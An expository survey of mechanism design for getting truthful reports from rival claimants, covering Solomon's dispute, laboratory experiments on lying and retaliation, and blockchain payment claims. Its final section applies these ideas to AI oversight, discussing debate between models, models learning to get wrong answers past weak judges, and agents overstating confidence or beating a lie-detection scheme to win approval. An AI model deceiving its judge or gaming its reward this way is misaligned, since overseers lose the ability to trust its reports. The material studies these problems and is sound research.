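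In the fragility theorem's main example, the buyer is better informed than the seller, so the seller believes a low report and doesn't challenge it. In the laboratory, the two were equally well informed, and sellers continued to challenge at least 85% of low reports that contradicted their own signals. Lying was still unprofitable, and the extra lies seem to have come from changes in what buyers expected. The share of buyers who thought that a lie would always provoke a challenge fell from 42% to 25%, and the share who thought that the truth never would fell from 48% to 36%. The experiment therefore confirms that a small doubt does a lot of damage, though mostly not in the way the example describes.

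Fear of a wrongful challenge can't explain all of the lying. In the second half of a session, 27% of buyers still lied when sellers could not challenge a report of 70 and signals were 90% accurate.

### Anger at a challenge

Aghion and colleagues deliberately made revenge expensive. A liar who refused the offer gave up 45 to cost the seller 75, or 60 cents for each dollar of harm. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, studied a version in which revenge could be much cheaper. The seller first chose how much effort to put into the item, and this effort determined its value. The buyer then announced a value, and with many possible values to choose from, he could understate it slightly.

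Most buyers told small lies of this kind, and sellers seldom challenged them. When a seller did, the buyer usually refused the offer that followed, so both players paid large fines and no trade took place. Across all challenges, buyers refused 80% of the time. After a small lie, accepting the offer would have earned the buyer more than refusing it, whatever he believed about the seller. When Fehr and colleagues let pairs opt out of the mechanism, most did.

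Carelessness does not explain the refusals, because careless buyers would also have accepted offers they should have refused. Two weeks before the experiment, the subjects answered a questionnaire about how readily they retaliate, and the more vengeful buyers told more small lies. These buyers presumably knew they would refuse the offer and expected the seller to guess this.

In the published article, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, attribute this pattern to reciprocity, a willingness to pay to hurt someone who has treated you badly. The online appendix to the article gives a formula for when an aggrieved buyer will refuse:

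r > (v − c) / (c + F₁ + F₂)

Here r is the most the buyer would pay to make the seller lose one dollar, v is the item's true value, c is the price in the offer, and F₁ and F₂ are the buyer's and seller's fines. The top line is what the buyer loses by refusing, and the bottom line is what the seller loses.

Suppose the item is worth 110, the buyer reports 100, the offer is 105 and each fine is 100. By refusing, he gives up 5 and costs the seller 305, which is less than 2 cents per dollar of harm. If the item were worth 200 and he still reported 100, he would give up 95, or 31 cents per dollar. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates that subjects in a related experiment would pay between 17 and 46 cents to cause a dollar of harm. That range fits both experiments, since buyers accepted when revenge cost 60 cents and refused after small lies. It also suggests that a liar would take revenge in the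 sale at 14 or 10, where doing so costs about 4 cents per dollar.

The breakdown therefore starts with the last move, when the buyer refuses. The seller foresees the refusal and doesn't challenge, so the buyer can safely lie. She may be angry too, but her revenge costs more than his. He has already lost his fine when he decides whether to refuse, while she can still avoid hers by not challenging. If the normal price is half the announced value, challenging a buyer who will refuse costs her 150 and him 160, so she pays 94 cents for each dollar he loses.

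By the formula, large fines also make revenge cheaper. But small fines don't solve the problem, since reducing each fine to 20 in the example raises the cost of revenge only from 1.6 to 3.4 cents. When Fehr and colleagues reduced the fines in their experiment, buyers still refused 65% of the offers that followed small lies, and only 34.5% of reports were true. Some buyers now reported the lowest possible value and accepted the fine, which made sense if they expected even a true report to be challenged. Only 36% of pairs kept the mechanism.

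The redesign in the 2021 article worked better and achieved high rates of truth-telling. It makes the seller feel aggrieved exactly when she should challenge, so her anger encourages her to do so. Economists have also tested a quite different design, with simultaneous reports and small fines.

### A claimant who would pay to deny the owner

A spiteful claimant, unlike a retaliating one, needs no provocation. Guha models her as gaining an extra amount m whenever her rival goes without the prize, even if the judge keeps it.

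In the fixed-price game, the painting is worth 100 to Ann and 20 to Beth, the impostor. Without spite, Beth would lose 40 by contesting at the price of 60. With spite, contesting leaves her with m − 40, so she will contest if m is more than 40. Ann foresees this and gives way to avoid her fine of 5, so Beth gets the painting for nothing.

The judge could raise the price, but it would have to be above 20 + m to deter a spiteful impostor and below 100 for a rightful owner without spite to pay it. If m is 80 or more, no price meets both conditions. If the owner were equally spiteful, she would pay up to 100 + m, and a suitable price would exist again. So spite does the most harm when only the impostor feels it, which is how Guha reads the biblical story.

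Guha's 2014 mechanism gives the prize to whoever values it more for its own sake, at no cost to either claimant, even if one or both are spiteful. The judge has to know limits on both claimants' values and on the amount of spite, but doesn't need to know which claimant is spiteful.

Guha's later paper describes a test for spite. The claimants speak in turn, and each says "mine" or "hers". If only one says "mine", she gets the prize. If both do, the judge keeps it and charges each a tiny fee. If neither does, the judge draws lots. A spiteful claimant always says "mine", because she would rather pay the fee than let her rival have the prize. A claimant who isn't spiteful says "hers" if she knows her rival will say "mine". If both say "mine", both are spiteful. Otherwise the judge repeats the game in the opposite order. If the same claimant wins again, she alone is spiteful. If the first speaker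 wins both times, neither is. The test works only if the claimants don't know in advance about the second round. It doesn't reveal who owns the prize.

Experiments on "money burning" suggest that spite is common. Guha cites Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in which two-thirds of subjects paid to destroy other people's earnings, and Abbink and Herrmann (2011), in which 10–25% destroyed other people's money for no gain. The wide range suggests that spite depends heavily on the setting. These figures measure how many people acted on spite, not how much they would have paid to do so. Beth would overturn the fixed-price game only if her spite were worth more than 40 to her, twice what she would pay for the painting.

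### Claimants that feel no anger

A claimant without anger or spite would accept the offer after a small lie, because refusing would only lose it money. That would fix the problem with the last move in Fehr and colleagues' experiment, but only if the challenger knew the claimant would accept. With the payoffs that Aghion and colleagues used, a seller gains by challenging a lie only if she thinks the buyer is more than 47% likely to accept. A calm buyer could therefore lie without being challenged if the seller thought he was vengeful.

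Expecting the other side to make mistakes and doubting the facts are matters of belief, not anger. A claimant without emotions could therefore still lie because it expected a wrongful challenge. It could also fail to think enough steps ahead, and researchers have since tested language models for this.

Human feelings also helped the mechanism. In the experiment on beliefs, 73% of truthful reports came from buyers who expected to lose money by telling the truth, which Aghion and colleagues take as a sign that they valued honesty for its own sake. Lies made up 53% of the reports in that analysis, but would have made up about 76% if every buyer had held the same beliefs and cared only about money. A claimant with neither anger nor a taste for honesty could therefore lie more often than the students did, unless it was better at predicting its opponent. Even with perfect predictions, it would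 have had little reason to be honest, since at the sellers' actual challenge rates the truth earned only 3.5 more than a lie, or about 35 Australian cents.

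## Simultaneous reports, small fines and a dislike of lying, 2008–2023

In Moore and Repullo's mechanism, the seller decides whether to challenge the buyer's report after hearing it, and this order causes much of the trouble. If she is slightly unsure of the quality, she may believe a false report and let it stand. In laboratory experiments, buyers feared a wrongful challenge or retaliated against a justified one. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, therefore had both parties report at once, in what they call the Simultaneous Report (SR) mechanism. The five economists included Holden and Kunimoto, who had helped prove the fragility theorem, and Wilkening, who had worked on the experiments.

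### Reporting before hearing the other side

Sun (2015), another of the five, worked out an early version in *Three Essays on Implementation Theory*. It uses the familiar sale, in which the item is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low:

1. The buyer and the seller each announce "high" or "low" without hearing the other. If they agree, the buyer pays 14 or 10 accordingly and the game ends.
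2. If they disagree, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and chooses between buying the item for 6 and a coin toss for it. Buying supports a report of "high", and the coin toss supports "low". The seller ends with 15 if his choice supports her report and loses 9 if it doesn't. A third party supplies or keeps the difference.

Sun's written rules reward the seller whenever the buyer accepts the offer. That would tempt her to contradict a true report of "high", since she would get 15 instead of 14. The payoffs in Sun's diagram avoid this because her reward depends on what she reported, as in step 2.

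At the last move the buyer has already lost the fine, so he buys if quality is high and takes the coin toss if it is low. The payoffs, with the buyer's first, are then:

| | Seller says "high" | Seller says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, buyer says "high" | 0, 14 | −1, −9 |
| High quality, buyer says "low" | −1, 15 | 4, 10 |
| Low quality, buyer says "high" | −4, 14 | −4, 15 |
| Low quality, buyer says "low" | −4, −9 | 0, 10 |

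The seller does better by telling the truth, whatever the buyer says. The buyer can foresee this, so he does better by agreeing with her. Both therefore report the true quality, and nobody pays a fine.

Backward induction assumes that players still trust each other's rationality after one of them has acted irrationally. Chen, Holden and colleagues use a less demanding standard, *initial rationalizability*, which assumes only that the players are rational and that they begin the game expecting each other to be rational, expecting each other to expect it, and so on. After a surprise, a player may believe anything, including that the opponent is irrational. This makes no difference in the sale, because only the buyer moves after a disagreement, and his best choice depends on what the item is worth to him, not on what he thinks of the seller.

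Under complete information, SR mechanisms can fully implement any social choice function by this standard. Sun assumes the judge can use money and lotteries, and money enters payoffs in the same simple way as in the sale. An SR mechanism has two stages however many claimants there are, whereas Moore and Repullo's version with money needs three moves for each claimant whose preferences the judge wants to learn.

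### Which doubts it survives

In the example of 40,000 sales described earlier, a seller with a high signal in the SR mechanism reports before hearing anything from the buyer, so she is still 99% sure that his signal is high too. If he is honest, she can expect about 13.8 from saying "high" and −8.8 from saying "low". This gap is large enough that a small doubt about his honesty would not change her answer.

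Sun's robustness result covers only doubts that leave each claimant almost certain of their own preferences, much like the doubts that Eccles and Wegner allow. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because the goal in the sale is not monotonic and the fragility theorem also applies to simultaneous reports.

The bad equilibrium returns if the low signal is probably correct whenever the two signals disagree. If the buyer always says "low", the seller again risks a refusal if she contradicts him, because he may think she has made a mistake. She therefore says "low" as well, and he gets a high-quality item for 10. The mechanism is safe when the buyer knows what the item is worth to him, but not when a surprising report can change his estimate of that value.

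### How people played it

Chen, Holden and colleagues also tested the mechanism in the laboratory. It performed well at getting people to tell the truth, whether they knew the state for certain or had some doubt. It produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than several earlier mechanisms. When both parties had to invest before they traded, it could also lead them to invest efficiently. People were willing to use it when given the choice, whereas most pairs in Fehr and colleagues' experiment had opted out of the older mechanism.

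The payoffs in the sale may partly explain the improvement. In the older mechanism, a seller who knows that quality is high and hears the buyer report "low" knows he has lied. She gains by challenging him only if she thinks he is more than 79% likely to accept the offer. In the SR mechanism, she doesn't yet know whether he has lied, and she would lose a lot by contradicting an honest buyer. If she thinks he is equally likely to lie or be honest, she does better by telling the truth as long as she thinks he is more than 42% likely to accept.

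The buyer needs about as much confidence as before. If quality is high, he should tell the truth only if he thinks the seller is more than 83% likely to do so. In the older mechanism, the threshold was an 80% chance of a challenge. Any improvement in his behaviour must come from better grounds for trusting her, or from motives other than money. A seller who reports before hearing the buyer has not accused him of anything, so a vengeful buyer may have less to resent.

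### A third home for the child

Gans and Holden adapted the SR mechanism to Solomon's problem. They replace the child's death with a third outcome in which somebody else raises the child. They assume that the true mother would rather see the child go to a third party than to a rival she knows to be a liar. The impostor, if she can't have the child, does not care who does. The rankings, best first, are:

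| | If Ann is the mother | If Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's ranking | Ann; third party; Beth | Ann; third party and Beth tied |
| Beth's ranking | Beth; Ann and third party tied | Beth; third party; Ann |

Under these rankings, the rightful claimant and the impostor feel differently about the prize going to somebody else, as Gans and Holden require. The judge doesn't have to compare how much the women value the child, so an impostor gains no advantage from being rich.

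The judge picks one woman at random as the proposer, and the other is the responder. Both name the mother at the same time. If they agree, the woman they name gets the child. If they disagree, both pay a small fine and the judge asks the proposer again. If she now accepts the responder's report, the judge gives the child to the woman the responder named and refunds the responder's fine. If she still disagrees, a third party gets the child.

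Suppose Ann is the mother and the judge has made her the proposer. If both women claim the child, Ann can give way, which sends the child to Beth, or insist, which sends it to a third party. She insists, so Beth can't get the child by claiming it and would only have to pay her fine. Beth therefore names Ann as the mother.

Now suppose that Beth is the proposer. If both women claim the child, Beth doesn't care whether she gives way or insists when the judge asks again. Ann gets the child if Beth gives way. If Beth insists, the child goes to a third party and Ann pays a fine. Ann prefers either result to letting Beth have the child, provided the fine is small, so she names herself. Beth would gain nothing by contradicting her and would be fined, so she names Ann. The same reasoning applies with the names exchanged if Beth is the mother.

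Unlike the biblical rankings, these satisfy Maskin's condition. If Ann is the mother, Beth likes seeing the child go to a third party no better than seeing it go to Ann, but if Beth is the mother, she strictly prefers the third party. "Ann gets the child" therefore ranks lower for Beth, relative to the third party, when Beth is the mother, and this makes her the whistle-blower that Solomon lacked. If both women said Ann was the mother, Beth could object and send the child to a third party, which she would want to do only if she were the mother.

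With these preferences, Solomon needs only one question. He could announce that if the women's reports differ, the child will go to a third party and both women will pay a small fine. If Ann is the mother, she does better to name herself whatever Beth says. Beth then has to choose between Ann getting the child and a third party getting it while Beth pays a fine, so she names Ann. Both women have a definite reason to tell the truth, and a small enough doubt about the facts would not remove it. The second question still gives the child another chance of reaching its mother if the women disagree by mistake.

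The result therefore depends on the assumed preferences. In the biblical story, the king offered no third home, so we can't tell whether the mother would rather have her child go to a stranger than to her rival. If she had no such preference, she would concede to avoid the fine.

A malicious impostor would rather a third party had the child than the true mother. Each woman then ranks the three outcomes the same way whether or not she is the mother, so only the fine can distinguish the mother from the impostor. If the impostor values keeping the child from the mother at 20, and the mother values keeping it from the impostor at 50, any fine between 20 and 50 will work. If the impostor's value were 60, no fine would work. The large fine that Gans and Holden prescribe against malice can therefore make the mother give up her claim.

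### Disputed payments on a blockchain

Gans and Holden's main application is "front-running", the copying of payment claims mentioned earlier. A blockchain is a public ledger that anyone can add to, so a program can read a claim before the ledger records it. The program then resubmits the claim with its own address and a higher transaction fee to get ahead in the queue. The contract doesn't identify the parties, so it can't determine who did the work.

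Gans and Holden add a clause that collects claims for a short period, 60 seconds in their test code. If only one claim arrives, the contract pays it. If two arrive, the clause lets one claimant withdraw. If that claimant withdraws, the other receives the money. Otherwise, the contract destroys the money or sends it to a third party.

A rightful claimant who would hate to see a thief paid will always insist. A copied claim therefore can't win, whichever claimant has the chance to withdraw, and its sender loses the transaction fee, which serves as the fine. Gans and Holden published the code and tried such contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

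If the rightful claimant did not care who else got the money, the claimants' preferences would be the same in both states, and the general impossibility result would apply. Gans and Holden suggest that the mechanism would still work if an indifferent claimant insisted anyway, perhaps because it had programmed its answer in advance. This assumes that claimants break ties by insisting, which the mechanism gives them no incentive to do.

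The clause can also fail if network delays make the rightful claim arrive after the collection period. The person who owes the money must not be the third party who receives it, or they could send a false claim to avoid paying. Destroying the money prevents this, but people who only want to do damage could still send false claims.

### How the fines can be small

The fine of 9 in the sale is almost as large as the price of a low-quality item. Smaller fines require less cash and give the parties less reason to renegotiate after something goes wrong. Abreu and Matsushima found in 1992 that a judge can make the fines as small as he or she likes by dividing the decision into many parts and fining whoever lies first, as in the ten-part game that Katok and colleagues tested.

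Suppose lying about the whole decision could gain a claimant up to 100. If the judge divides the decision into 101 parts, lying about one part gains less than 1, so a fine of 1 is enough to deter it. The judge does not know the true state, so the judge defines a lie by comparing the reports on each part with an earlier report. The earlier report is honest because there is a small chance that it alone will decide between two options that the claimant who made it cares about.

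The 1992 mechanism therefore produces the desired outcome with a probability just below one, which economists call *virtual implementation*. Abreu and Matsushima's 1994 mechanism produces it exactly, but only by assuming that claimants discard weakly dominated strategies, the assumption that Chung and Ely later showed to be fragile. In the version in Sun's thesis, claimants take turns, and backward induction leads to exactly the desired outcome, with arbitrarily small payments that nobody makes in equilibrium.

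Smaller fines make the game longer, because halving the fine doubles the number of parts. Sun concedes this, so the game's simplicity is open to debate. Katok and colleagues' students stopped partway through an argument with ten parts, so few people are likely to follow one with a hundred. Sun uses the same method to shrink the payments in the two-stage mechanism, which brings back much of the reasoning that the two stages had made unnecessary.

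Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues use a finite mechanism in which each claimant reports both her own preferences and the whole state. The report of her own preferences replaces the whole number in Maskin's mechanism, so there is no contest to name the highest one. It can also serve as a challenge to the state another claimant has reported. If the claimants settled on a wrong outcome, lotteries would give each of them a reason to report her own preferences truthfully. Those reports would contradict the false state, so the wrong outcome can't be an equilibrium.

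The mechanism works with two claimants, even if they choose their messages at random, and it still works if there are small doubts. Nobody pays anything in equilibrium, and with three or more claimants the threatened payments can usually be tiny. But it can implement only monotonic goals. It would work for Gans and Holden's version of Solomon's problem, but not for the sale.

Both approaches assume that claimants reason their way to an equilibrium. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) instead offers a finite mechanism for claimants who follow simple learning rules. This kind of behaviour had defeated the mechanisms in Ponti's study. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* lists two open problems: finding simple, finite mechanisms for claimants with incomplete information, and developing a systematic theory of what a judge can achieve when claimants are not fully rational.

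### Claimants who would rather not lie

All these designs need claimants whose preferences over outcomes change with the state. Two people who simply want the same cash prize don't meet this requirement, but a judge can still succeed if one of them even slightly dislikes lying.

In a mechanism by Kartik and colleagues, Ann and Beth simultaneously name the rightful winner of a prize worth, say, 100. The judge gives the prize to whoever Ann names. If Beth's report differs from Ann's, Ann pays a fine of 200. Beth never pays anything.

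Beth's report can't change who gets the prize or how much money she ends up with, so if she dislikes lying at all, she tells the truth. Ann foresees this. If Beth is the rightful winner, Ann would end up with 100 − 200 = −100 by naming herself and 0 by naming Beth. She therefore names Beth. If Ann is the rightful winner, both women name Ann, and she gets the prize without a fine.

A dislike of lying helps because claimants care about what they say as well as what they get. Suppose Ann wins whichever name Beth reports. Beth prefers to name Ann if Ann is the rightful winner, and to name herself if she is the rightful winner. Her preference reverses, as Maskin's condition requires, although the outcome is the same. Kartik and Tercieux observed in 2012 that every social choice function becomes monotonic once preferences include messages in this way.

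Matsushima used a preference for honesty in 2008, with lotteries, small fines and at least three claimants. In 2012, Dutta and Sen doubted that mechanisms without contests over whole numbers could work as well with only two claimants. Kartik and colleagues proved that they can if the judge can punish one claimant without affecting the other. The reasoning takes two steps and involves no weakly dominated strategies, so small doubts do not lead to bad outcomes. If both claimants prefer honesty, the judge can give either of them Ann's role and needs to know only how large a fine is enough. If only one does, the judge must also know which one. Whether honesty trained into an AI model counts as such a preference is a separate question.

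Ann also has to trust Beth's honesty. If Beth is the rightful winner, Ann will concede only if she thinks Beth is more than 75% likely to tell the truth. A fine of 1,000 would lower that threshold to 55%, but it would also give Beth more power to hurt Ann. Beth pays nothing to impose the fine, so even a little pleasure in Ann's loss may outweigh a slight dislike of lying. And if Beth often faced the same judge, she might profit from a reputation for always naming herself, because Ann would then concede even when she was the rightful winner. Someone with no stake in the prize and no grudge against Ann would be better suited to the role of honest reporter.

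Honest reporters are much less useful if the judge follows the majority. Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024) show in *Truth by Consensus* that majority rule can't guarantee true reports of an event that everyone saw, even if some reporters are compelled to be honest. In their experiment, subjects routinely misreported the event when they could gain by it. A majority can outvote an honest minority, whereas in Kartik and colleagues' mechanism one honest claimant determines whether the other pays a fine.

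### The wording of the question

A dislike of lying can only affect a message that could be a lie, so Kartik and colleagues define the preference relative to the messages available. They note that someone may mind misreporting her own preferences but not somebody else's.

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested the effect of wording on 159 people at Texas A&M University. In their experiment, two workers each report whether they are a beginner or an expert, and a manager assigns work and pay based on the reports. A beginner earns the same whichever she reports, but claiming to be an expert raises her colleague's pay from $2 to $4. Truth-telling is an equilibrium, but so is everyone claiming to be an expert, and the workers prefer the second. A result Repullo proved in 1985 implies that any mechanism that achieves the manager's goal regardless of what the workers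 believe about each other must also have this second equilibrium.

Some subjects had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". Others typed neutral labels such as "Option A", with the same consequences. When a false report was an explicit lie, subjects moved from the equilibrium that suited the workers towards the truth. The managers earned more, with little loss of efficiency. In another variation, workers could decline to answer, so a beginner who claimed to be an expert risked earning less. That change alone had a smaller effect.

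This was a harder test than the theory requires, because the dislike of lying had to compete with the wish to help a colleague, while in the theory it only has to break ties. Brown and colleagues also cite a review by Abeler and others of 90 studies with about 40,000 subjects, who typically rolled a die in private and earned money according to the number they reported. On average, the subjects gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

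Who hears the lie may also matter. In an experiment on political reform, *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* found that more people acted on their true private information if doing otherwise meant lying to another participant. The effect appeared in a setting with reduced social distance between participants, so a judge who relies on it should have claimants state the disputed fact in plain words to a person rather than pick a code on a form.

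## When the claimants are AI models: what makes the truth matter to them

The mechanisms in the earlier sections depend on the disputed facts affecting what the claimants want. A mother would rather give up her child than see it die, and a buyer will pay more for a better item. An AI model's preferences may not depend on the facts in this way. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs more than others. If they reward it whenever the judge accepts its report, it will try to get its report accepted whether the report is true or false.

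### Two models that only want to win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is a well-known proposal for getting the truth from rival models. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each model tries only to maximise its chance of winning. If the judge could check nothing they said, the models would be like two people who want the same cash prize, and the impossibility result for identical preferences would apply.

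Debate therefore relies on the judge being able to check a small claim. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice, one of the models, gives a total for the whole range and a count for each half. If the total is false, at least one of the counts must be false too, and Bob, her opponent, points to a false one. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If both play well, Alice wins exactly when her total is true. Whether the total is true therefore affects how the game goes, even though the models' goals are the same either way.

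Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they accept that only experiments can show where it holds. As they also point out, debate cannot settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin, and Solomon's dispute was of that kind.

A dishonest model can also build an argument whose faulty step its opponent cannot find in a reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) counters this by penalising fragile arguments. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice lists 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her entries are false. Bob can check one at random with a better than one in four chance of finding a false one, and over repeated debates he is very likely to succeed. If she had listed only 50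 papers, a single false entry could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check them all. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her argument is this fragile. For claims that models can break down in a robust way, honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. A human still has to judge the last small claim correctly.

Recent experiments give debate qualified support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate between AI models raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single model arguing for one answer did not help. AI judges weaker than the debaters showed no comparable gain in most settings, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that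 a critic helped a weak AI judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Adding a critic raised the model's peak accuracy from 73% to about 75%, which closed 45% of the gap to training on the correct answers, and accuracy held up much better after the peak. But the researchers had to limit how much the critic wrote, because otherwise it won almost every debate by being long-winded. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks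 such as needless jargon also moved human judges' verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

When the judge can't follow the arguments, something else has to make a true report better for the model than a false one. It could be evidence, a dislike of lying, information that overlaps with another model's, a way of reasoning that the judge can predict, or a later event that shows which report was true.

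### Evidence that only a truthful model can produce

A model that reports a flaw in a program can sometimes supply an input that makes the program crash. The judge can check the report by running the program on that input, without understanding the code or knowing anything about the model's motives. A model that had invented the flaw could not produce such an input. When this kind of evidence is available, it is the best of the five remedies.

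A judge can get the truth even from claimants who would prefer to hide it. If they can withhold evidence but not fake it, the judge can assume the worst about anything they fail to show. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) notes that such a sceptical judge can always get the claimants to reveal the whole truth. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between the informed parties sometimes has the same effect when the judge is not sceptical.

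Often only one side can prove its claim. A critic can show that a program is flawed by making it crash once, but no single successful run proves that the program is sound. If the critic produces no crash, the program may be sound, or it may have a flaw that the critic has good reason to suspect but can't trigger. The judge can't assume a flaw in every such case, because then it would never run any program.

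### A trained dislike of lying

Developers can also try to train models to be honest, and this seems to have some effect. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. This kind of honesty doesn't depend on evidence, payments or a later event. In the mechanism by Kartik and colleagues, even a slight dislike of lying is enough, because the rules leave one claimant with nothing to gain from a lie.

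A judge who only listens to both sides needs much more. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari 2021) models two equally informed rivals who want opposite decisions. Each reports how good an option is, and is worse off the further its report is from the truth. Some lying occurs in every equilibrium. In certain equilibria the judge still always makes the right choice, but Vaccari shows that these depend on implausible jumps in what the judge believes. In the more plausible ones, the rivals mix truth and lies unless the case is extreme. In extreme cases both tell the truth, because a lie large enough to change the decision would hurt the liar more than the new decision would help. A moderate dislike of lying would therefore help most when a program is clearly safe or clearly dangerous, and least in the close cases where the judge most needs help.

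It is also uncertain whether trained honesty would last if later training rewarded winning. When Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to behave badly, the rewards in training overrode the instruction and the model's accuracy still improved. Rewards for successful lies might also weaken a good disposition. This evidence is only suggestive, since an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than a trained habit.

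### Information that overlaps

Models that have examined the same program should notice many of the same things, so a judge could reward each one according to how well its report fits the others'. This is the idea behind peer prediction, the subject of the next section. *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes that a language model read the reports and set the rewards. If it can recognise a false report as inconsistent with the true ones, telling the truth is an equilibrium, and nobody has to wait for later events to show which reports were true.

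The proof assumes that the reporters care only about their payments and not about the decision. Rival claimants compete because they do care about the decision. They may also gain by agreeing on a consistent false story.

### Lies that the judge can predict

Glazer and Rubinstein, who compared the two exam invigilators' stories, call their general method "magical implementation". It relies on a judge who knows how claimants search for a lie. When two reports conflict, the judge assumes each in turn is true and checks whether the other claimant's search could then have led to the other report. If only one report passes this test, the judge believes it.

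Glazer and Rubinstein give a small example with four possible states. Ann deserves the prize in states 1 and 2, and Beth deserves it in states 3 and 4. Both know the state, but neither knows which states favour her. The judge gives each of them a list of pairs and explains that she deserves the prize if the true state appears in at least two pairs on her list:

- Ann's list is {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4}.
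- Beth's list is {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}.

Both lists describe the conditions correctly. Each woman looks up the true state and reports it if it appears in two pairs. If it appears in only one, she tries the other number in that pair. In state 1, for example, Ann finds 1 in two pairs and reports it. Beth finds 1 only in {1, 4}, so she looks up 4, sees that it appears in two pairs, and reports 4.

| True state | Ann reports | Beth reports |
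|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

No two rows are the same, so the judge can identify the state. If Ann reports 1 and Beth reports 4, Beth must be lying, because in state 4 Ann would have reported 2.

This method may suit AI models better than people in one respect, because a developer can run copies of a model through thousands of practice disputes and record which lies it chooses. But a claimant who understands the method can still beat it. In state 1, Beth could report 3 instead of 4. The judge would then see the reports he expects in state 3 and give her the prize. More capable models are more likely to reason this way. Glazer and Rubinstein's paper is also public, so a language model may have learned this strategy from it.

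### A bet on what happens later

Suppose that two models dispute whether a program has a flaw, and neither has any evidence that the judge can use. If the flaw is real, there is a 30% chance that it will cause a visible failure within a year. The judge offers to sell a bet that pays 100 if this happens. Assuming that such payments matter to the models, the bet is worth

- 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27 to a model that is 90% sure of the flaw
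- 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3 to a model that is only 10% sure of it

At a price of 15, the first model expects to gain 12 by buying and the second expects to lose 12, so their choices reveal what they believe. The bet creates the missing preference reversal, because whether a model prefers to buy the bet or keep the 15 now depends on whether it thinks the flaw is real.

However, buying the bet also counts as reporting to the judge that the program is flawed, and a model may gain from being believed. For example, its developers may reward it for every flaw that the judge accepts. If this gain is G, buying is worth 27 + G to the confident model and 3 + G to the doubtful one, and the price has to lie between these two values.

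| Gain from being believed (G) | Prices that separate the models |
|---|---|
| 0 | between 3 and 27 |
| 40 | between 43 and 67 |
| 60 | between 63 and 87 |
| 70 | between 73 and 97 |

If G is 40 or more, both models buy at a price of 15 and the judge learns nothing. If he knows that G is between 40 and 60, he can charge 65. If G could be anywhere between 40 and 70, no single price works, because he would have to charge more than 73 (70 + 3) to deter a doubtful model with a lot to gain and less than 67 (40 + 27) to attract a confident one with little to gain. A single price works only if the judge can narrow G to a range of less than 24, the difference between 27 and 3.

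With a bigger prize, he can know G less precisely. If the bet pays 1,000, he needs to know G only to within 240. But if the flaw has a 0.3% chance of being discovered instead of 30%, the margin with the original prize shrinks from 24 to 0.24. The bet is therefore least useful for flaws that stay hidden until they do serious damage.

The margin also depends on the two models having very different beliefs. Suppose a model could have any level of confidence, and the judge wants to hear only from those that are more than 50% sure. The right price is then 15 + G. Each percentage point of confidence changes the value of the bet by 0.3, so if the judge is wrong about G by only 3, he sets the dividing line ten percentage points away from 50%.

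All this relies on the program's later behaviour to check the claims, since the judge never reads the code. The mechanisms of Moore and Repullo and of Glazer and Ma don't need this check, because their claimants' preferences already depend on the disputed fact.

The judge's decision can also prevent verification. If he scraps every program that a model bets against, no failure can occur, and an honest model always loses its stake. If he scraps nine out of ten, the bet is worth 2.7 to the confident model instead of 27. To check the warning, he could run the program in a sealed environment, or sometimes run it despite the warning. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) cites a similar result for decision markets, in which forecasters bet on the consequences of a decision. Forecasts in these markets stay truthful only if the decision maker gives every option some chance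 of being chosen.

### When the judge does not know the stakes

Lovén and Tarkoma study an AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. The agent receives one reward for accuracy and another if the overseer lets it act. They measure accuracy with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which an agent that cares only about its score does best by reporting its true belief. In the common quadratic version, an agent that believes p and reports r expects to lose an amount proportional to (p − r)².

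Suppose the overseer wants to approve agents that are at least 80% sure of success. An agent that is p sure and reports r loses 100 × (p − r)², and approval is worth 1 to it. If the overseer approved every report of 80% or more, some less confident agents would exaggerate. So he approves only reports of 90% or more. An agent that is 80% sure would lose 100 × 0.1² = 1 by claiming 90%, which is exactly what approval is worth. Less confident agents would lose more, so they don't claim 90%. Agents that are 85% sure do claim it and get approval. The overseer therefore approves only the agents he wanted to, even though many reports are false.

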